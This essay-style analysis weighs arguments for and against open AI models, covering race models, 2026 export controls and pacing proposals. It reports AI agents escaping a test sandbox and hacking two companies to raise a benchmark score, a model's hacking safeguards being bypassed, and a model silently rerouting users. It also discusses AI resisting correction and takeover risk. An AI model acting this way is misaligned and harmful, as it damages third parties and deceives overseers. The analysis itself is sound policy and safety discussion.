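Alexander complained that he couldn't tell what future the founders were trying to prevent, so he considered several possibilities. He thought that if AI progressed slowly and one company dominated it, the situation would resemble Microsoft's with Windows. People were terrified that Microsoft would exploit its position, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and anyone who disliked Windows could use Linux. If a company did use AI to become too powerful, he wrote, "the government will break it up", as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. He also didn't expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor much, since people can copy software almost for free.

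The remaining threat is someone whose AI makes them stronger than the government. Alexander guessed that a government would act once it noticed anyone about a quarter as powerful as itself, so an AI user could overpower it only if the AI improved too quickly for officials to respond. But openness wouldn't help in that case either, because many people would have roughly equal AIs only very briefly. If such an AI did obey its owner, publishing the research would help the people the founders were afraid of.

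This is a good argument against the founders' position. Shared AI works as a counterweight only if events move slowly enough for people to use it, and in that case regulators and competitors can probably act too. Alexander accepted that openness would have some benefit in a slow, controllable world, but he thought it far too small to outweigh the risk that a careless developer would use the published work to build something that killed everyone.

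His reply covers companies much better than governments. In most of his examples the government restrains others, and he wrote little about who would restrain it. He did mention that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it used two bombs and then, in his view, mostly failed to press its advantage before other countries caught up. That is a single case, and the monopoly lasted only four years. He also had no institutional answer to a company that builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI in secret. He wondered, half joking, whether Google's Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than the alternatives, and admitted that he would prefer constitutional government.

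So far competition has gone roughly as he expected. Google now competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies in advanced AI. But openness contributed to this. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Google's competitors built on it.

### From a single ruler to a few suppliers

Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is the fullest restatement of the argument since 2015. He wrote it against proposals to set and enforce safety standards for developing powerful models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. He concluded that a developer that has to guarantee safety will keep the model private and offer the public a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

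Howard thought this would create a dangerous gap. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its inner workings and use it to build better models faster, so their lead grows. Competitors must then get full access too, either by spending about $100 million on training or through bribery, blackmail and theft. Howard feared that groups rich or unscrupulous enough to obtain what he saw as the most powerful technology in history could become more powerful than any state. He thought licensing would make matters worse, because established companies would capture the licensing board, and the board itself might become the most powerful body in the world. He asked, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" and wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

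Howard's argument is recognisably the one the founders made in 2015. He shared their fear that a few people would hold overwhelming power, and their confidence that good people will outnumber the rest. He added the claim that safety rules would themselves concentrate power. In his view, people who hold a model's weights also have much more power than people who only use it as a service. The founders had no reason to discuss this difference because they planned to share everything.

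Howard's warning about concentrated power is in tension with another part of his essay, where he called the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective" because people can easily copy weights and volunteers could train models together on gaming computers. If so, licensing wouldn't keep the technology in a few hands for long. He could answer that the rules would bind only the law-abiding, so spies and criminals would get the full model while schools and small businesses would not. That would be bad, but quite different from a handful of companies becoming more powerful than any state.

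Later in 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They warned that governments can cause "concentrations of power in ways that hurt competition and innovation" by rushing into the wrong kind of regulation. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student four years earlier. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models, which may be why they didn't propose any particular rule.

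Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the company's open-source AI policy in an open letter in July 2024. Meta's accompanying post, quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), claimed that open-source AI "guards against concentrating power in the hands of a small few". Hasnain's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* reproduces a passage in which Zuckerberg rejected closing American models to keep them from China. He thought China would steal them anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies have poor defences against espionage, and that closing them would therefore only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

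By July 2026 the worry had become mostly commercial. Nvidia's open letter argued that competition keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights create rivalry among cloud providers, chip makers and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. It also warned that a few closed models could become single points of failure. It did not mention the earlier fears of an AI a million times more powerful than a person, or of someone seizing control.

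The concern about dominant companies has returned in much more detail than Altman gave it in 2015. The founders' larger fear, that nobody could resist a single holder of AI, is prominent in Howard's essay but missing from the Mozilla statement and the 2026 letter. Musk still had this fear in July 2023. He said that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023), but he responded that summer by starting another AI company.

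### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government gave people a more concrete reason to want models that nobody can take away. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted security partners.

A US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive did not cover its other models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude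 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. A senior government official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

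The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after nearly nineteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

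Anthropic had already acted on its own that week to limit some uses of Fable. At launch, when a request looked like distillation, Fable passed it to an older model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The think tank concluded that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies, and that officials can use safety measures to punish companies they dislike. It recommended putting more effort into repairing vulnerable systems and less into deciding who may use a model.

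These events support Alexander's view of companies. The government stopped one of the world's leading AI developers from selling its best product three days after the launch, and did not need a rival AI to do it. But the events also show a gap in his reply, because for people outside the United States the government was the problem. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* quotes Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who accepted that Washington might have real security concerns but said that Europe couldn't keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

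The market effect was nearly the opposite of what Howard had feared from licensing. In July, Fortune (2026) described the American system as still "essentially a licensing regime". But the first company it hurt was a leading closed developer, and open-weight competitors benefited.

### Open weights as insurance

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights the day after the directive. It took advantage of the timing, posting that it believed in "a different path" when "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Developers told The Information that they had been hurt by building on Fable and were becoming more interested in open models.

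It is hard to tell how many customers switched because of the directive, because Chinese models were already popular. Gordon reports that in the week before his article, Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. They were also much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of V4 Pro's output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, was trying out GLM-5.2 and Kimi, but its chief executive presented this as a way to control costs. Banks and other regulated businesses remained wary of Chinese models because of data security, and an analyst quoted in CTech's *A ‘mini DeepSeek moment’ for Chinese AI* expected "partial routing", in which companies send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and leave the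 rest with American suppliers.

Governments talked more about building AI than about downloading it. French politicians pointed to Mistral, and the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted Europe to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, another American company with closed models. The European Commission had already published its plan for technological independence on 3 June. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to Gordon, predicted that governments would explore Mistral's models and "capable Chinese open-source models", but a forecast is weaker evidence than a government actually running one.

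Open-weight models also weren't always the best replacement for Fable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* includes a test of how well models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, in which Fable scored 1,587, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. An office that lost Fable would therefore have done better with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling. Web developers had more reason to try GLM-5.2. It came second in a ranking based on people's votes, with 1,593 points to Fable's 1,654, ahead of every version of Opus 4. On the usual scale for such scores, that gap means people would prefer Fable's work to GLM-5.2's about 59% of the time.

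In June an open-weight model was a useful alternative for some kinds of work, but it would have mattered far more if Washington had cut off every American model. A downloaded copy protects people against that. A hospital that uses one to summarise patients' records can keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or Z.ai decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, or China's government restricted their export, the hospital's model would still work but would fall further behind every month.

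*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) gives some reason to think that demand for this insurance will last. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected foreigners' data. The Obama administration made its surveillance more transparent and added safeguards, but distrust continued, and the European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry notes that by 2026 some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 projects to develop their own AI.

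### Who has the chips, and who decides to release

Someone who can download a model may still be unable to use it on a large scale, let alone build the next one. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They argued that a few large companies control the computing power, data and main software tools for building AI, so even a very open model doesn't by itself create real competition or democratic access. They also thought companies used talk of openness to influence regulation in their favour.

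GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone use its weights, even commercially, but the model is too large for most people's computers. Its 753 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, more than twenty times the memory of the best graphics cards for gaming. Kimi K3 is almost four times larger. Most people who use such a model will rent time on somebody else's machines, and Nolan cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

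This weakens the step that Musk and Altman didn't defend. Suppose that a university and a technology company download the same model, and that the university can run ten copies at once while the company can run 100,000. Their AI is equally capable in one sense, but the company can get 10,000 times as much work out of it. The company can also build on everything that others publish while keeping its own improvements private. Altman explicitly allowed this in 2015, when he told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work wouldn't have to share the result. Openness can narrow the gap between a leader and everyone else, but it can't close the gap on those terms.

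A related difficulty is the cost of training. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a large model. He adds that if open developers rely heavily on distillation, they partly depend on closed developers' spending. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks open models might reduce the concentration of power, but he is cynical about the companies that promote them. Nvidia, for instance, benefits when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

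The companies that can pay to train models also decide whether to publish them, and they change their minds. Meta had once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", which gives a company a reason to release models if it fears depending on someone else's. In 2025 it delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its most advanced future systems closed. That summer OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a more capable closed model. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, saw an emerging consensus among American developers to publish older capabilities and sell the newest ones.

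Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, supports openness but concedes that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to build the best models, and that they may share them only while another business funds the work. He argues that the alternative is worse. If nobody publishes capable models, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent an essential tool from a handful of companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

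Defenders of open weights have a good argument about prices. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can offer the model to customers, so the developer can't charge whatever it likes. A closed developer can still charge a great deal for abilities that no open model has, as Anthropic did with Fable, but only until an open model catches up. The lag is four to seven months, which puts a fairly tight limit on a dominant company. That limit depends on somebody continuing to pay for new open models.

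They are also right that holding the weights gives people a kind of control that a service can't. A company can run the model on its own machines, so its data never reaches the developer, and can adapt the model without asking permission. Brooks counted more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's and 160,000 of Alibaba's by August 2025. Widder, West and Whittaker's objection doesn't rule out this benefit, but having one's own version of Meta's model is far from enough to resist Meta.

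The argument that open weights make countries independent is weaker. A country that downloads a model no longer needs the developer's permission to use it, but it still needs chips and electricity, and may need foreign cloud companies. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. Lagodinsky proposes pooling computing power, which would address a need that open weights do not.

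None of these replies helps much against a group with an overwhelming lead that wants to seize control. People elsewhere would have models several months behind and far fewer chips to run them on. If a delay of several months doesn't matter much, a broad coalition might still resist, especially if it included governments. If the delay matters a great deal, Alexander's objection applies, and the published models would arrive too late to help.

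### Amodei's authoritarian state

Amodei shared the founders' fear that a single holder of AI would become dominant, but he worried mainly about governments. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that his primary concern was an authoritarian government, most likely China's, building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more thoroughly than before. He considered it "irrelevant" whether anyone released the weights of such models, and wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Altman had also come to worry about states. In February 2023 he wrote that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, Fortune reported.

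Models get predictably better as developers use more computing power, and China can't make enough advanced chips of its own, so Amodei believes it can't overtake the United States without American ones. He therefore asked for tighter chip controls and for action against distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He agrees with Widder, West and Whittaker that computing power is important, but they were worried that a few large technology companies had so much of it, while he wants to preserve America's advantage.

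He is probably right about the case he describes. A government can train a model in secret whether or not other people publish theirs, and published models give it more to build on. Musk and Altman's original reply would be that everyone else needs powerful AI to resist such a government. But other governments and their armed forces are best placed to resist it, and they could arrange access with closed developers. Zuckerberg's point about espionage is a better reply to secrecy than to export controls, because a spy can carry a model's weights on a thumb drive but not a data centre, although smugglers do get some chips through, as Amodei himself complains.

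America's allies have a stronger objection, because Amodei's plan would leave the most capable AI with American companies, under the authority of the government that cut those allies off in June. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, told Fortune that he didn't want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Anthropic responded to its own treatment in June by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. That would protect American developers quite well but do less for a hospital in Finland, which has no say in what the law allows.

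## The warning that openness favours the least careful developer

Musk and Altman worried about who would control powerful AI. Alexander thought they had overlooked the earlier problem of whether anybody could control it. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean somebody had worked out how to make one obey.

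### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two imagined researchers racing to build the first superintelligent AI. Dr. Good knows a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, so she will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and only wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good.

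Publication takes that advantage away. Suppose that Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and puts its work on the internet, but decides not to build a superintelligence until it has finished testing. Dr. Amoral could never have made the discoveries himself, but he downloads the work, runs it on his supercomputer and builds a superintelligence first. Alexander thought openness would let the most careless person set the pace of development, because anyone can push the latest published design as far as it will go, and that person will do so first.

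The argument depends on a hard takeoff. Alexander's example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He thought something like this was plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suggested that the difficult part may be finding a few basic principles, after which researchers could reach and then pass human intelligence mostly by making the system bigger.

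The warning also depends on powerful AI being hard to control. Computers do what people tell them to do, which is often not what people meant. After years of work by Google's engineers, Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers towards the edge of a canyon. Google can patch Google Maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched. A hard takeoff would make control harder, because tests on an AI with the intelligence of a cow reveal little about how it will behave a month later, when it has far more options.

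If both premises are false, OpenAI's plan makes the most sense, because many people would have roughly equal AIs and could adjust them until they worked properly. If only the second is false, the danger is Dr. Evil instead of Dr. Amoral, and publication helps him too.

Alexander wrote little about a world in which AI is hard to control but improves slowly. He seems to have assumed that slow progress would give people time to solve the control problem. Dr. Amoral's mistakes would appear first in weak systems, where other people could survive them, learn from them and perhaps pass laws against him. Openness would still help him, but a single reckless download wouldn't decide the outcome for everyone. The years since 2015 have looked more like this world than the one Alexander feared.

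### What Bostrom thought openness would do

Bostrom's 2016 paper contains a version of the warning that relies less on a sudden leap. He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as practicable. In the short term he expected it to spread existing techniques faster, a small benefit because so much was already public. He was less sure about the somewhat longer term. Companies invest in research partly because they can profit from keeping it secret, so a rule forcing them all to share might reduce investment. But he thought one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress a little, and that this would be good on balance.

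In the long term, Bostrom worried more that openness would make the race closer than that it would make it faster. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up near the front, and the leader can't pause without being overtaken. His example was a control mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that reduce the AI's performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far in front can choose the safe one.

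Bostrom added that when many developers are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it becomes harder for all of them to agree not to. These arguments assume that reaching superintelligence first matters a great deal and that making AI safe takes time. They don't require AI to advance from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence in a month.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who all build on the same published code may produce AIs with the same flaw. Even if the AIs do compete, that may not help people. He pointed out that modern humans competed with each other constantly, and this did little to help the other hominid species.

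He favoured some kinds of openness. He thought that sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also wanted developers to be open about their goals and how they govern themselves, since a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. He thought outside researchers might judge a system's safety better than the people building it, who can more easily fool themselves about its safety than about its abilities. In his view, openness about abilities helps governments prepare but may also intensify the race. Krakovna suggested dividing the code itself. A developer could publish the part that defines the AI's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them, so that outsiders could check the goals without being able to run the AI.

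Bostrom noted that timing might reduce the conflict. Anything a developer publishes long before advanced AI exists will have spread widely by the time it arrives, so a developer could start open and close later. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had proposed much the same in a private email in January 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

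### A race in numbers

Bostrom had already studied races of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

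Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.0 and a rival has 0.6, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. The rival can score 0.6 by abandoning all precautions, so the leader can give up 0.4 for safety and still win. If the leader publishes its research and the rival reaches 0.9, the leader can give up only 0.1. The chance of disaster then rises from 60% to 90%, even though the leader is no more reckless than before.

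Most rivals don't hate each other that much, so the model includes a number for enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the rival has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to catch up. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival stops trying to catch up when these are equal, which happens when *s* = Δ/*e*. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 allows 0.2.

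Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does knowledge. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut its precautions to almost nothing, while teams without this knowledge all take moderate precautions. This is why Bostrom suspected that openness about abilities could be harmful even if it revealed nothing about how to build an AI. Extra teams generally add to the danger, but they make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. The winner of a large field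 is then likely to be good enough not to need the risk.

The model also gives some support to people who favour sharing. Armstrong and his colleagues listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If the leader's publication raises the rival to 0.9 but also reduces enmity from 1 to 0.25, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. In the model, then, sharing lowers safety only if it closes the gap faster than it reduces enmity.

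A more serious limitation is that the model has a single winner, on whom the whole outcome depends. In 2026 several companies sell comparable AI systems, and a company that comes second for a few months loses customers but survives. It therefore has less reason to cut corners than a developer in the model, unless it believes that one of the next few systems will decide the whole race.

### Followers who leave no room to slow down

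Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed ones, so the opportunity that Alexander described for Dr. Amoral hasn't yet arisen. The warning therefore persists as Bostrom's worry that leaders will have no time to be careful when followers are close behind.

Employees of the leading companies made this argument in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it too. The letter described every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for tools to make a coordinated slowdown possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

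A week earlier OpenAI had given people a reason to want such tools. It revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of hacking ability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences.

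Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that same month, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the leading laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

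In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a general pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed a legal limit on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These proposals require leads of very different lengths. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so a leader could wait 60 to 90 days once and stay ahead. After two or three such waits, a follower that hadn't waited would have caught up. With the current gap, a leader could wait an extra year or two and stay ahead only if the followers slowed down too.

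It is less clear that open weights are to blame for this. Publishing K3 didn't make Moonshot any more capable. In the race model, suppose a closed developer is at 1.0, Moonshot is at 0.9 and ten other companies are at 0.5. When Moonshot publishes, the ten rise to about 0.9, but the leader's margin is still 0.1, because it depends only on the nearest rival. The margin would disappear if the leader published. The race argument is therefore a good reason for the most advanced developer to keep its weights private, but a much weaker reason to stop anyone else from releasing theirs. OpenAI could sign the industry letter defending open weights without contradicting its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as Willison records.

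Followers' releases can still narrow the lead indirectly. One of the ten companies might improve on K3 and overtake Moonshot. Free models also take customers from the leaders, who then have less money for safety work and more reason to rush out the next product. The greatest difficulty may be agreeing on a slowdown. Six companies might negotiate one, but Moonshot has given everyone else a starting point only a few months behind the leading models, and some of them will not want to join. This is less worrying because most of them lack the computing power to catch up.

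Anthropic apparently doesn't want its pacing plan to bind these companies. A post on X written from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, says the company would prefer to limit "the pace of the very best models" and leave alone developers who are catching up, including open-weight ones. It adds that this would hurt the leading companies' business. That is a fair answer to people who accuse Anthropic of using safety to suppress competition, but it makes the plan harder to sustain. The leading companies' advantage would shrink for as long as they kept to the limit, and the pressure to abandon it would grow. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to the September proposal on roughly these grounds.

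### The dispute over distillation

Amodei answers that objection by proposing to increase the lead first, through the chip controls and the action against distillation that he had called for in July. Distillation helps a rival even when the American developer publishes nothing, because the rival can collect millions of answers from a closed model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also condemned the practice. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic still thought its Chinese rivals were using unauthorised distillation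 to close the gap rapidly. By then the US government had considered sanctions, according to Axios.

The other side mostly defends distillation, as the industry letter did, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes it as fairly common. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The letter did not defend unlawful extraction, so the two sides disagree less about principle than about how much of what Chinese companies do is unlawful and how far the government should go to prevent it.

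Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, one where democracies have a commanding lead over China and one where the two sides are roughly level. The Decoder reports that the company expected a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its chip controls. That is about as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants to spend on safety.

But Amodei's account of distillation suggests that leaders could slow down even without a larger lead. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but could not make its models match or surpass American ones. A company that depends on copying a better model has nothing to copy once it catches up. If the leaders paused, such followers would nearly catch up and then slow down too, while followers who do most of their own research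 would overtake them. So the more its rivals rely on distillation, as Anthropic says they do, the less Anthropic would lose by pausing.

A crackdown could also make the race more hostile. In the race model, the leader's safety level stays at 0.2 if its lead doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and also to reach agreements with it on AI safety. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear threats such as biological weapons made with AI. That seems plausible for a few extreme dangers, but it is harder to see why China would accept a general limit on the speed of AI development that preserved an American lead.

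### How hard the takeoff has been

AI has not made the jump Alexander described, from the intelligence of a cow to superintelligence in a month. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. That is extremely fast compared with most technologies, but it took years, and the public could use many of the models in between. Alexander was closer to the truth in guessing that researchers could get a long way by making systems bigger. K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights as GPT-2, though he didn't foresee how long that growth would take or how many chips it would need.

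The hard-takeoff premise looks stronger in 2026 than it did a few years ago, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped optimise the cluster of chips it ran on, and that one of its changes made the cluster generate text more than 20% faster. According to Willison, Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool. In June Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build its successors.

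Faster progress isn't necessarily a hard takeoff, though. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build. If AI halves that time once, a new generation arrives every six months, and there are six in three years. If each generation instead cuts the time needed for the next by a third, the intervals are 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on, which never add up to more than 36 months however many generations there are. In practice, something would interrupt this series, such as a chip shortage or experiments that take a fixed time to run. The 2026 evidence shows that AI is shortening the intervals, but it will take several more generations to tell which pattern they follow.

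The other premise, that powerful AI is hard to control, has held up better. OpenAI's agents attacked companies without being asked to. Amodei described them as behaving like a fanatically devoted collective, and reported similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. Alexander would have expected this behaviour, but probably not from developers with large safety teams, since he imagined the careless developer as someone who had downloaded their work. Because the agents were not very powerful, people could investigate what had gone wrong. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Alexander feared that tests on weak systems would be of little use, but they are much more useful in a slow takeoff.

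The time for learning from small failures may be short. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. If he is right and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone, including people who would not test it first, could download a model that capable starting sometime between about July 2027 and April 2028.

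If the leaders' progress keeps accelerating, a five-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability. Open-weight developers would then put less pressure on the leaders, and the main danger would be a careless leader. But followers can also use AI to speed up their research. Willison mentions that K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on K3's own architecture, so anyone who downloads K3 can use it as a research assistant. To start a hard takeoff, Dr. Amoral would need a model that could do nearly all the research by itself, and enough chips to run a great many copies.

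## Detecting and studying a model requires access to it

Alexander and Bostrom worried that careless developers would build on published work, but in 2019 some researchers pointed out that defenders build on it too. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 partly because it feared people would use it to write fake news. These researchers argued that the best tool for recognising a model's writing was the model itself. If so, a developer that kept its model private would make it harder for everyone else to spot machine-written text.

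This argument is much narrower than a general case for openness, and it is fairly easy to test. It holds only if a detector built from the generator is clearly better than any other and defenders cannot get such a detector unless the developer shares the weights.

### The Grover experiment

The main evidence came from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to match a given headline, date and news site name. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and the same architecture as GPT-2. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters trusted the new versions slightly more than the originals (2.42 against 2.19, on a scale that went up to 3).

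They then compared several detectors. Each one trained on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones, and was then tested on 8,000 more, one at a time, so guessing would have scored 50%. Besides Grover itself, adapted to classify articles instead of writing them, they tried the two smaller versions of GPT-2, Google's BERT, which reads a text in both directions, and FastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and short phrases occur. These are the results for articles by the largest Grover:

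| Detector | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% |

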